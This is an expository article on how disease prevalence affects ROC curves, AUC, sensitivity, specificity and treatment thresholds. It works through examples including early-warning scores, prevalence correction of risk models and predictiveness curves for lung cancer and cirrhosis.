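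To see why, let f(r) be the share of people whose risk is r. A fraction r of them become cases and a fraction 1 − r do not, so the distribution of risk is r f(r)/π among cases and (1 − r) f(r)/(1 − π) among non-cases. In the low-risk population, a person at 2% is four times as likely to become a case as a person at 0.5%, so cases cluster at the top of the range. In the high-risk population, a person at 51% is only 1.04 times as likely to become a case as a person at 49%, so cases and non-cases have almost the same distribution of risk.

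For evenly spread risks, Stern's general formula for AUC simplifies to

AUC = 1/2 + width / [12π(1 − π)]

This also follows from Wei and colleagues' formula for the average difference in risk between two people, because that difference is a third of the width of the range when risks are spread evenly across it.

Stern's result is consistent with the proof that AUC does not depend on prevalence, because the two hold different things constant. Stern moves the mean of the risk distribution while keeping its shape and width the same. The proof assumes label shift, in which prevalence changes but the score distributions among the diseased and among the non-diseased stay the same. Label shift from a prevalence of 1% to 50% would multiply everyone's odds by 99, so risks that ranged from 0 to 2% would range from 0 to 67%, and the AUC would still be 0.668.

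Because AUC depends on how widely risks vary, even a perfectly calibrated model usually has an AUC well below 1. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) gives examples of the highest AUC such a model can reach. It is 0.83 if risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It is 0.89 in a population with an average ten-year risk of 2.5%, where one person in a hundred has a risk above 23%, and 0.76 in a population with an average of 10%, where one person in a hundred has a risk above 40%. A heart-risk model could therefore have a much lower AUC in the higher-risk population than in the lower-risk one without being any worse.

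### The same genetic variants at different prevalences

So and Sham (2010), in *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, simulated a change in prevalence that comes close to label shift. They simulated a million people using the frequencies and odds ratios of 30 genetic variants linked to prostate cancer. They changed only the constant in the risk equation to produce prevalences of about 0.5%, 1% and 10%. The AUCs for the same set of variants were almost identical across the three prevalences.

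Changing the constant multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The population keeps the same genes while more of its members fall ill, so the mix of genes among cases and among non-cases changes slightly, which means this is not quite label shift. So and Sham attribute the stable AUC to people staying in the same order of risk. That cannot be the full explanation, since Stern's two populations could have their members in the same order too. The AUC also depends on how much more often people near the top of the order fall ill than people near the bottom, and constant odds ratios keep that contrast nearly the same.

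So and Sham got a different result when they held constant how much of the variation in people's "liability" to the disease the variants explained. In their model, liability follows a bell curve, and people fall ill if theirs exceeds a threshold. When the variants explained 5% of the variation, AUC fell from 0.678 at a prevalence of 0.5% to 0.622 at a prevalence of 10%. For a rare disease, the threshold is far out in the tail of the curve, where a small difference in liability changes the risk by a larger factor. Variants that explain 5% of the variation must therefore have larger odds ratios for a rare disease than for a common one.

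### Sicker patients and healthier controls

Even when disease causes the features, label shift can fail, because the mix of people who share a diagnosis can differ between populations. Suppose the test in the running example detects 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones. If half the cases in population A are severe, its sensitivity in A is 0.80. If only a fifth of the cases in B are severe, its sensitivity in B is 0.71, and the AUC falls to 0.755 even if specificity stays at 0.80. Fawcett and Flach accepted this part of Webb and Ting's criticism. In their own example of mobile phone fraud, types of fraudster differ in behavior, and one type can grow faster than another.

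Medical researchers call such variation between groups of patients the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, show how it can arise when a diagnosis depends on a cutoff, as diabetes does on blood glucose. Because every measurement contains some error, a test mostly misclassifies people whose true value is close to the cutoff. In one simulation they raised the average value in the population, which made the disease more common. A larger share of people with the disease then had values well above the cutoff, and a larger share of people without it had values just below the cutoff, so sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Each varied by about 30% over the range of prevalence.

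Referral can have a similar effect. Patients who reach a specialist often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Referred patients without the disease may have a condition that resembles it, which makes false positives more likely.

Case-control studies can inflate both sensitivity and specificity because, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, they tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". The paper cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which case-control designs overestimated diagnostic performance about threefold compared with cohort designs. The case-control study of population B in the previous section gave the right answers only because its participants were typical of the sick and healthy people in B.

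Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In a study of the general population, it has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, the chance that a patient with a positive result is infected is 78% when calculated from the hospital figures and 50% when calculated from the general-population figures.

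### Sensitivity and specificity in published studies

In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (2023), Murad, Lin and colleagues analyzed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. They left out case-control studies because their prevalence is artificial. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the studies into four groups by prevalence and compared the groups' odds of a correct test result.

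| Prevalence group | Odds of a correct result in diseased people | Odds of a correct result in non-diseased people |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Second | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest | 1.47 | 0.47 |

Sensitivity was higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common. If a test had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 in the group with the lowest prevalence, these ratios would give it a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.65 in the group with the highest.

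An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses found a weaker pattern. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that prevalence was significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity in about one in three of them. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence, but sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, compared referred and non-referred patients using 156 studies of 13 tests. The median prevalence was 32% among referred patients and 19% among the others, so Murad's results would suggest higher sensitivity and lower specificity after referral. But all seven signs and symptoms had higher sensitivity before referral, by between 3 and 30 percentage points. Ultrasound for sinusitis was 22 points less sensitive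 before referral, and rapid tests for streptococcus performed about equally well in both settings. Many of these differences were uncertain. The confidence intervals for the two settings overlapped for every sign and symptom except loss of smell as a sign of COVID-19.

Some of the association with prevalence may come from errors in the reference test, the procedure researchers use to decide who has the disease. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people each, with prevalences from 10% to 90%. When the reference test was perfect and the accuracy of the test under study was constant, estimated accuracy had almost no correlation with prevalence. When the reference test had 95% specificity, estimated sensitivity rose strongly with prevalence (a correlation of about 0.86) and estimated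 specificity fell even more consistently.

The running example shows how large this error can be. Suppose researchers evaluate the test against a reference test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the two tests make their errors independently.

| | Population A (π = 20%) | Population B (π = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity and specificity | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Estimated sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.28 |
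| Estimated specificity | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Estimated AUC | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Among 10,000 people in B, the reference test correctly identifies 80 of the 100 diseased people but also labels 495 healthy people as diseased. The test under study correctly gives most of those 495 a negative result, but the researchers count these results as missed cases. The test therefore looks almost useless in B, although it works as well there as in A.

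Lu and colleagues also found that accuracy is associated with prevalence when the same characteristic affects both accuracy and the chance of having the disease. Differences in accuracy between subgroups are not enough on their own. In their simulation with a perfect reference test, a characteristic that made disease more likely but harder to detect produced a correlation of −0.60 between prevalence and sensitivity. In the simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, the characteristic was the average value of the trait, and sensitivity rose with prevalence instead. The direction therefore depends on the characteristic, which is consistent with Vijfschagt and colleagues finding differences in both directions.

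### Comparing AUCs from two real populations

If a diagnostic test's AUC differs between two populations by more than chance can explain, researchers should compare how severe the cases were, how the people without the disease were recruited, and how good the reference test was.

A prognostic model's AUC may differ between two populations only because risks are more spread out in one of them. To check this, researchers can first make sure the model is well calibrated in the new population, and then use Stern's formula to calculate the AUC that its predicted risks imply. If the observed AUC is close to the implied AUC, the spread of risks explains the change. If it is clearly lower, the model ranks people less well than its predicted risks imply.

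Equal AUCs are harder to interpret. Van Amsterdam argues that if both AUC and calibration stay the same, the populations probably did not differ enough to test the model. A diagnostic model has passed a more demanding test if its AUC stays the same while its calibration changes. But an AUC can stay the same because two changes cancel out. Suppose the cases in B are milder than in A, which lowers sensitivity to 0.71, and the people without the disease are healthier, which raises specificity to 0.89. The AUC is still 0.80. A doctor who assumed label shift would tell a patient in B who tested positive that their risk of disease was 3.9%, when it was 6.1%.

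## How the same ROC curve leads to different decisions

A patient's risk of 6.1% rather than 3.9% changes the decision if the treatment is worth giving at a risk of 5% or more, but not if it is worth giving only at 10% or more. Doctors therefore need a threshold before they can use a predicted risk, and they set it by weighing the benefits and harms of treatment.

### Deriving the treatment threshold

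Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, sets out a derivation that goes back to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. A doctor has to choose between treating a patient and only monitoring them, without knowing whether they have the disease. Let B be the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treatment to a patient who does not. If the patient's risk is r, treatment has an expected benefit of rB and an expected harm of (1 − r)H. The two are equal at the threshold t, so tB = (1 − t)H, which gives

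t / (1 − t) = H / B

t = H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treating a diseased patient is nine times the harm of treating a non-diseased patient, the threshold is 10%. If the benefit is 49 times the harm, the threshold is 2%.

The same formula applies to preventive treatment. Suppose a drug always prevents a disease, but its side effects lower the patient's quality of life from 1 to 0.95. Without the drug, a patient who develops the disease has a quality of life of 0.50. Then H is 0.05, B is 0.45, and the threshold is again 10%.

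Prevalence does not appear in the formula. Doctors in populations A and B who offer the same treatment to similar patients should therefore use the same threshold, even though far more people in A will have risks above it.

### When a test result can change the decision

A test can change a decision only if the threshold lies between the risk after a negative result and the risk after a positive one. If both risks are above the threshold, the doctor should treat the patient whatever the result, and if both are below it, the doctor should not treat.

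| Treatment threshold | Population A (risk of 5.9% or 50%) | Population B (risk of 0.25% or 3.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Treat everyone | Treat people who test positive |
| 5% | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
| 10% | Treat people who test positive | Treat no one |

At a threshold of 10% the test is useful only in A, at 2% only in B, and at 5% in neither. Higher prevalence does not always make a test more useful, because it can raise the risk after a negative result above the threshold, so that patients who test negative need treatment too.

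We can also hold the threshold at 10%, or odds of 1/9, and ask at which prevalences the test is useful. A positive result multiplies the prior odds by 4, which puts them above 1/9 if the prevalence is above 2.7%. A negative result divides the prior odds by 4, which puts them below 1/9 if the prevalence is below 31%. The test is therefore useful at prevalences between 2.7% and 31%. For a threshold of 2%, the range is 0.5% to 7.5%.

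In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer called the lower limit of this range the testing threshold and the upper limit the test-treatment threshold. They also allowed for the risks of the test itself, which make the range narrower. Suppose the test does a tenth as much harm as an unnecessary treatment, so that H is 1, B is 9 and the test costs 0.1. Testing is better than treating no one if

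0.8π × 9 − 0.2(1 − π) > 0.1

which means a prevalence above 4.1%. It is better than treating everyone if

0.8(1 − π) − 0.2π × 9 > 0.1

which means a prevalence below 27%.

A test can also be useful for one decision about a patient and useless for another. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) gives the example of a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a bone in the wrist. The probability of a fracture before the scan is 5%, and the CT scan has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%. A positive scan raises the probability to about 15%, and a negative one lowers it to about 1%. If a cast is worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more, the scan determines who gets one. If an operation is worthwhile only at 50% or more, neither result justifies operating. Many of the surgeons in the study neglected the prior probability to some degree in cases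 like this.

The threshold still needs checking even when the AUC is very high. *Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (Lendrem, Lendrem and colleagues, 2018) discusses a blood test for food allergy with a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 92% and an AUC of 0.99. About 6% of people in the UK have a food allergy, so 56% of positive results in the general population would be false alarms. The risk of having an allergy would be 44% after a positive result and 0.2% after a negative one. Most plausible thresholds for further testing lie between those two risks, but a doctor who wanted to be more than half sure before acting would need another test.

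### Finding the best cutoff on a ROC curve

When a test gives a continuous score, the doctor also has to decide which scores count as positive. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) proposed using decision theory to make this choice.

Lowering the cutoff slightly moves the test a little further along its ROC curve. Sensitivity rises by a small amount Δs and the false-positive rate by a small amount Δf. Per person in the population, the extra true positives bring a benefit of π × Δs × B and the extra false positives a harm of (1 − π) × Δf × H. Lowering the cutoff is worthwhile as long as the benefit is larger, that is, as long as

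Δs / Δf > [(1 − π) / π] × [H / B]

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. If higher scores always mean higher risk, the curve gets flatter as the cutoff falls, so the best cutoff is where

slope = [(1 − π) / π] × [t / (1 − t)]

Using the best cutoff is the same as treating everyone whose risk is at least t. The slope of the ROC curve at a cutoff is the likelihood ratio for a score exactly at that cutoff, so multiplying it by the prior odds gives the odds of disease for a person with that score. At the best cutoff those odds are t / (1 − t), so the person's risk is t.

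Provost and Fawcett reach the same rule in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* by calculating the expected cost of the errors at each point. In their example, negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. If both errors are equally costly, the best point is where the slope is 5. If a missed case costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the best point is where the slope is 1/5, much further up the curve.

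In Hanley and McNeil's CT data, the best cutoff depends on prevalence. The likelihood ratio, which is the slope of the ROC curve, was 18.8 for a rating of 5, 1.14 for a rating of 4, 0.38 for ratings of 3 and 2, and 0.10 for a rating of 1. Suppose doctors should act on a risk of 10% or more. If 1% of patients have abnormal images, the slope must be at least 11, so only a rating of 5 justifies action. At a prevalence of 20%, the slope must be at least 0.44, so a rating of 4 is enough. At 47%, the prevalence in the study, the slope must be at least 0.13, so doctors should act on every rating except 1.

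The exponential score from Gasparini and Sacchetto's formula has the same AUC as the yes/no test, and we can apply the rule to it in populations A and B.

| | Population A (π = 20%) | Population B (π = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Required slope at a threshold of 10% | 0.44 | 11 |
| Best sensitivity | 83% | 28% |
| Best false-positive rate | 46% | 0.6% |
| Required slope at a threshold of 2% | 0.08 | 2.0 |
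| Best sensitivity | 100% (treat everyone) | 50% |
| Best false-positive rate | 100% | 6% |

At a threshold of 10%, the best cutoff in B is so strict that it flags only 28 of the 100 diseased people in a population of 10,000, along with 64 people without the disease. This is still better than the yes/no test, which is useless in B at that threshold. The exponential score can be useful there because its highest values have very large likelihood ratios, whereas a positive yes/no result always has a likelihood ratio of 4. So two tests with the same AUC can differ in usefulness even when prevalence and threshold are the same.

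### The threshold hidden in Youden's index

Researchers often choose the cutoff with the highest Youden's index, partly because calculating it requires neither prevalence nor costs. The index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. Putting a slope of 1 into the rule gives t = π, so this cutoff is best only if the treatment threshold equals the prevalence. Using it means treating people with a risk of 20% or more in A and 1% or more in B, as if a missed case were 4 times as bad as a false positive in A and 99 times as bad in B.

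Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes this criticism with an example of 120 people and three cutoffs. Sensitivity and specificity at each cutoff are the same whether 25% or 75% of the people have the disease, so Youden's index selects the second cutoff in both cases. When false positives and false negatives are equally bad, a cost-weighted index selects the third cutoff at 25% prevalence and the second at 75%. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would consider a missed lung cancer worse in women than in men merely because fewer women have the disease.

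He accepts that the index can suit a health system as a whole. Where a disease is rare, a positive screening result may only send people to see a doctor, so false positives do little harm, whereas where it is common, a positive result may lead directly to an invasive procedure. In these settings the threshold does rise with prevalence, but because the consequences of a positive result differ.

Health researchers use the slope rule. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applied it to liver stiffness, an indicator of scarring, and calculated the best cutoff for each of six scenarios. It also reported the cutoffs with the highest Youden's index.

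### Early-warning scores in hospitals

Hospitals use early-warning scores, which combine measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, to alert staff when a patient may soon deteriorate. On general wards, patients deteriorate on about 2% of patient-days. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) compared two made-up scores at this prevalence.

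| | Red score | Blue score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen cutoff | 85% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 30% |
| Patients evaluated per deterioration found | 9 | 3 |
| Alerts per day per 100 patients | 16 | 6 |

(With a positive predictive value of 30%, the Blue score would in fact give closer to five alerts a day.)

Romero-Brufau and colleagues prefer the Blue score because staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. Of the roughly two patients in every hundred who deteriorate each day, the Red score identifies 1.7 and the Blue score 1.4. The Red score identifies 0.3 more but also produces ten more alerts. About one in 33 of these extra alerts is correct, so at these cutoffs the Red score is better only if a 3% risk of deterioration is enough to justify checking a patient.

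The choice would be different on a ward where 20% of patients deteriorated each day. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the Red score would detect three more deteriorating patients per day and produce eight or nine more false alarms. It would be the better choice at any threshold up to about 25%, with the AUCs unchanged at 0.93 and 0.88.

The paper recommends reporting sensitivity at each usable cutoff, along with a measure of the workload from alerts, such as the positive predictive value or the number of alerts per day. It accepts that most alerts will be false, because checking on a patient is quick and missing a deterioration can be fatal.

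In a real case, an 18-year-old student donated blood, and her sample repeatedly tested positive for HIV on one test while a second test was inconclusive. The first test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, so a positive result multiplied the odds of infection by about 200. But only about 0.02% of female college students her age had HIV, so her risk after the positive result was about 4%. That risk justifies more testing but is far too low to tell her that she is infected.

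### Correcting risks for a new prevalence

So far the doctors in B have known the right risks. Suppose instead that they use a model from A without adjusting it. Its AUC is still 0.80, but it assigns a risk of 50% to people who test positive, whose real risk is 3.9%, and a risk of 5.9% to people who test negative, whose real risk is 0.25%.

The doctors make worse decisions, however. With a threshold of 10%, they would treat all 2,060 people who test positive out of 10,000. Only 80 of those have the disease, and a threshold of 10% means that one useful treatment makes up for nine unnecessary ones. The 1,980 unnecessary treatments therefore outweigh the 80 useful ones, and patients in B would be better off without the model. With a threshold of 2%, the doctors would treat all 10,000 people, including the 7,940 who test negative.

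The doctors need to apply the odds correction for label shift, which becomes an addition on a logarithmic scale:

log-odds in B = log-odds in A + (log-odds of π_B − log-odds of π_A)

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is −1.39 for a prevalence of 20% and −4.60 for 1%, so the correction from 20% to 1% subtracts 3.21 from each person's log-odds. This lowers a risk of 50% to 3.9% (log-odds from 0 to −3.21) and a risk of 5.9% to 0.25% (log-odds from −2.77 to −5.98). In a logistic regression, which adds up a person's risk factors on the log-odds scale, the correction changes only the constant.

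Machine-learning models often need this correction because researchers train them on artificially balanced data. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts whether a lung nodule is malignant, trained on 357 malignant nodules and 322 benign ones. It was right about 75% of the time. If only one nodule in a hundred were malignant, using the same model would send almost one person in four for further examination. The correction for that population, −4.70, lowers a predicted risk of 90% to 7.6%. Only predictions above 99.1% would still exceed 50% after the correction.

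Raising the cutoff on the uncorrected predictions to 99.1% would lead to the same decisions. But Le Folgoc and colleagues object to relying on adjusting the cutoff after training, because a model trained with the wrong prevalence may also learn the wrong relationship between the features and the disease. They build the prevalence into the training instead. Adding a constant to the log-odds is exact only if the original risks were right for the model's training data.

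The correction also depends on label shift and can do harm without it. A prognostic model like van Amsterdam's may already give the right risks in B, in which case the correction would turn a correct 10% into 0.45%.

Doctors also need to know the prevalence in B, which is often uncertain. Manski recommends working with a range. If the prevalence in B is between 0.5% and 2%, the risk after a positive result is between 2.0% and 7.5%. Doctors with a threshold of 10% need no better estimate, since the whole range is below their threshold, but doctors with a threshold of 5% do, since the risk could be above or below it.

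### Tests that do worse than the base rate

Meehl and Rosen discussed a related problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. If 90% of patients do not have a disorder, predicting "no disorder" for everybody is right 90% of the time, so a test has to be right more often than that. Meehl and Rosen complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test met this standard. They had also noticed colleagues confusing the probability of a sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign, as *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts.

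The proportion of correct results, which Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, calls the hit rate, is

π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

The yes/no test has an accuracy of 80% in both A and B. Predicting that nobody has the disease is right for 80% of people in A and 99% in B, so the test is only as accurate as that prediction in A and much less accurate in B.

The hit rate gives a missed case the same weight as a false positive, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. In A, the risk after a positive result is exactly 50%, so the test and the base rate are equally good. At this threshold, the test is better than the base rate only if the prevalence is between 20% and 80%.

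A test that fails Meehl and Rosen's standard can still be worth using if the two errors are not equally bad. With a threshold of 2%, finding one case in B is worth 49 false positives. The test finds 80 cases there and produces 1,980 false positives, or about 25 for each case, so it is useful even though predicting "no disease" for everyone would be right far more often.

### Does the ROC curve help anyone choose a treatment?

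Manski writes that he is "not aware of any use of the ROC that coherently informs clinical decisions". He considers sensitivity and the false-positive rate irrelevant to choosing a treatment, because they describe people whose disease status is already known. He thinks researchers report these rates largely because they are easier to measure than predictive values, which require a representative sample of patients whose disease status researchers can establish.

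Manski's claim is too strong. Provost and Fawcett's formula combines a ROC curve with prevalence and costs to give the expected cost of every cutoff on the curve. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is the one where a patient's risk equals the treatment threshold, and Manski's paper uses the same decision rule. He also accepts the step that connects the formula to this rule, noting that Bayes' rule turns sensitivity, specificity and prevalence into predictive values. His practical objection is that researchers often estimate sensitivity and specificity in unusual groups of patients and do not know the prevalence precisely.

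He is right about AUC and about the curve on its own. In the CT data, the best cutoff ranges from the strictest to almost the most lenient depending on prevalence, and the curve doesn't show which one a doctor should use. Provost and Fawcett themselves write that a ROC graph "does a poor job of aiding the choice of classifiers" unless one classifier is better everywhere.

Researchers can use a ROC graph to rule out some tests before they know the prevalence or the costs of errors. Provost and Fawcett plot all the available tests on one graph and draw the convex hull, the tightest boundary around their points that never bends inward. A point below this boundary is never the best choice, because at any prevalence and any ratio of error costs, some point on the boundary has a lower expected cost. Researchers can discard tests that never reach the boundary and choose among the others once they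 know where doctors will use them. Smits similarly considers AUC suitable for the early development of a test, when nobody needs a cutoff yet.

The curve is less useful to a doctor who already has a well-calibrated risk for the patient, because the doctor can decide by comparing that risk with the treatment threshold. Each point on the curve also uses one cutoff for everybody, whereas Manski lets the threshold differ between patients. If two patients both have a risk of 8%, but one would accept the side effects of treatment at a risk of 5% and the other only at 15% or higher, the doctor should treat only the first.

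## Measures of how far a prediction moves people's risk

Because patients' thresholds differ, researchers who evaluate a test often do not know which threshold doctors will apply. They can still describe how the test changes people's risks. In population A, everyone starts at 20% and moves to either 50% or 5.9%. In population B, everyone starts at 1% and moves to either 3.9% or 0.25%. Several measures summarize these movements. All depend on prevalence in their original form, and rescaling removes that dependence from only some.

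### The predictiveness curve

Huang, Pepe and Feng (2007) proposed the predictiveness curve in *Evaluating the predictiveness of a continuous marker*. The curve shows the whole distribution of risk by plotting each predicted risk against its percentile, the share of the population at or below that risk.

For a yes/no test, the curve is a single step. In A, it stays at 5.9% up to the 68th percentile, above which everyone tests positive, and then jumps to 50%. In B, it stays at 0.25% up to the 79th percentile and then jumps to 3.9%. On an axis from 0 to 100%, the curve for B is hard to distinguish from the bottom of the graph, even though A and B have identical ROC curves.

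*Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* (Gleiss, 2025) gives a real example of such a step, from 578 COVID-19 patients, 14.7% of whom died in hospital. The predicted risk of death was 10.7% for the 45% of patients who had no fever on admission and 18.0% for those with fever.

The area under the curve is its average height, which is the average predicted risk. If the predictions are well calibrated, this average equals the prevalence. In A, the area is 0.68 × 5.9% + 0.32 × 50% = 20%, and in B it is 0.794 × 0.25% + 0.206 × 3.9% = 1%. A useless test gives everyone a risk of π, so its curve is a horizontal line at that height. A perfect test gives a curve that stays at 0 until the last fraction π of the population, then jumps to 100%. At a given prevalence, the actual, useless and perfect tests all have the same area under their curves, so a better test can raise some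 people's predicted risks only by lowering others'.

The graph also shows what share of people are above or below any threshold. At a threshold of 10%, 32% of people in A are above it and nobody in B is. At 2%, everyone in A and 20.6% of people in B are above it.

In *Integrating the Predictiveness of a Marker with Its Performance as a Classifier*, Pepe, Feng and colleagues drew the curve for 5,519 men in a prostate cancer trial, 4.7% of whom had high-grade cancer. Their model estimated risk from prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a protein in the blood), age, a physical examination and any earlier biopsy. Suppose men with a risk of 20% or more would have a biopsy and men with a risk below 2% would decline one. The model put 2.2% of men in the first group and 39.0% in the second, which left 58.8% in between. With thresholds of 10% and 5%, only 25% were in between.

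Adding the other factors to PSA hardly changed the curve. The share of men with a risk of 20% or more rose from 1.2% to 2.2%. Pepe and colleagues could not have made this comparison from standard ROC curves, because a ROC curve does not show which point corresponds to a risk of 20%.

Researchers who know the prevalence can draw a predictiveness curve without a cohort. In *A parametric ROC model based approach for evaluating the predictiveness*, Huang and Pepe (2009) showed how to derive the curve from a ROC curve using case-control data. Their method can also combine data from populations that have similar ROC curves but different prevalences.

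### Lung cancer and cirrhosis

In *Evaluating Prediction Model Performance*, Chiu (2025) applied the curve to 23,839 people in Taiwan who were diagnosed with lung cancer in 2017 or 2018. The model predicted death within five years from age, sex, smoking, cancer type and stage, treatment and a few other factors. The average risk was 55.4%.

| Predicted risk of death within five years | Share of patients |
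|---|---|
| Below 10% | 25.1% |
| Above 75% | 50.1% |
| Within 10 percentage points of the average | 5.1% |
| Within 5 percentage points of the average | 2.2% |

Three-quarters of patients had a risk below 10% or above 75%. The AUC of 0.89 indicates good discrimination but does not show this spread of risks. The model included treatments such as surgery and palliative care, which doctors choose partly based on how long they expect a patient to live. The curve therefore describes what is known after treatment has been chosen, and a newly diagnosed patient's risk would be less certain.

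A predictiveness curve can look impressive merely because the model is overconfident. Before recalibration, Chiu's model gave 23.4% of the 47 patients with large cell carcinoma a risk near 0% and 61.7% a risk near 100%. These predictions were too extreme when compared with actual deaths. Chiu therefore made each prediction with a model fitted to other patients, adjusted the predictions to match observed deaths, and averaged the results over repeated resamples of the data. Gleiss likewise advises comparing curves only between calibrated models.

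Competing risks are events that prevent the outcome a model predicts. For example, a patient with cirrhosis who receives a new liver, or dies in an accident, can no longer die of the original liver disease. Tao, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Predictiveness Curve Assessment under Competing Risks for Risk Prediction Models*, extended the predictiveness curve to account for such events. They fit a risk score on half of the patients, then estimate how often the outcome occurs at each level of the score in the other half. The curve plots these estimated frequencies, so it can be approximately right even if the original model was not.

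They applied the method to 415 patients in Palermo who had received a shunt to relieve pressure in the veins around the liver. Over five years, 47% died of liver disease. About 25% of patients had a risk below 40%, about 22% had a risk above 60%, and roughly half were in between. The average risk was close to that of the lung cancer patients, so prevalence does not explain why so many more patients were near the middle. The cirrhosis model had only five predictors, none as informative as cancer stage. The estimates are also less precise. At the 80th percentile the risk was 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 71%.

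### Mean risk stratification

*Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance* (Katki, 2018) uses a single number, mean risk stratification, to measure how far a test moves people's risk. It is the average absolute difference between a person's risk after the test and the prevalence.

To derive a formula, let p be the share of people who test positive. Their risk rises from π to the positive predictive value (PPV), so they contribute p × (PPV − π) to the average. Both p × PPV and π × sensitivity are the share of the population who have the disease and test positive, so this contribution equals π × (sensitivity − p). The share who test positive is

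p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Subtracting this from the sensitivity leaves (1 − π) × J, where J is Youden's index. The people who test positive therefore contribute π(1 − π)J. Those who test negative contribute the same amount, because the average risk has to remain π and the falls must balance the rises. Hence

mean risk stratification = 2π(1 − π)J

The test moves a person's estimated risk by an average of 19.2 percentage points in A (2 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.192) and 1.2 percentage points in B (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.0119).

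Mean risk stratification has appeared under other names. Total gain, the area between the predictiveness curve and the horizontal line at π, is the average distance between people's risks and the prevalence, so it equals mean risk stratification for a yes/no test. Total gain is also the Pietra index before standardization. Standardizing divides it by 2π(1 − π), its value for a perfect test, and gives J. The average difference in risk between two randomly chosen people, which Wei and colleagues use, also equals mean risk stratification for a yes/no test.

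When a test gives a score, these names no longer refer to the same quantity. Mean risk stratification then depends on the cutoff. Katki proves that it is highest when everyone whose risk is above the prevalence counts as positive, and that this maximum equals total gain. For the exponential score with an AUC of 0.80, total gain in A is 15.1 percentage points, while the average difference in risk between two people is still 19.2.

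*The extension of total gain (TG) statistic in survival models* (Choodari-Oskooei, Royston and Parmar, 2015) adapts total gain to studies that follow patients for different lengths of time. In a breast cancer study, the paper's model moved patients' predicted chance of surviving two years without a recurrence by an average of 13 percentage points, a third of what a perfect model would achieve. In Chiu's lung cancer data, total gain is 33 percentage points. With the same ROC curve but a prevalence of 1%, total gain would be 1.3 percentage points.

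Prevalence also limits what any test can achieve on this measure. A perfect test would have a mean risk stratification of 32 percentage points in A but 2.0 in B. The imperfect test in A moves risks almost ten times as far as a perfect one would in B. More generally, Katki reports that a perfect test for an uncommon disease does no better on this measure than a test with an AUC of 0.55 for a disease ten times as common.

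An average change in risk over everybody can hide a large change for a few people. A perfect test in B would raise the risk of one person in a hundred from 1% to 100% and lower everyone else's by one percentage point. A weak test for a disease with a prevalence of 10% could produce the same average change without making anyone nearly certain of whether they have the disease.

### Choosing who should have a genetic test

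Katki applied the measure to mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The "disease" in this example is carrying a mutation. Guidelines in the United States and the United Kingdom recommended a genetic test for women whose family history gave them more than a 10% chance of carrying one, while some prominent researchers wanted to test all women. Katki looked at a model called BRCAPRO, which calculates this chance from family history, and measured how informative it was at different cutoffs.

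The data came from 4,589 Ashkenazi Jewish volunteers in the Washington area, 102 of whom carried a mutation. Katki had no comparable data for the general population, where mutations are about a tenth as common. He therefore ran BRCAPRO with the lower prevalence as its starting point and counted every non-carrier nine times.

| | Ashkenazi Jews | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of mutations | 2.3% | 0.26% |
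| Most informative range of cutoffs | 0.78% to 5% | 0.07% to 0.56% |
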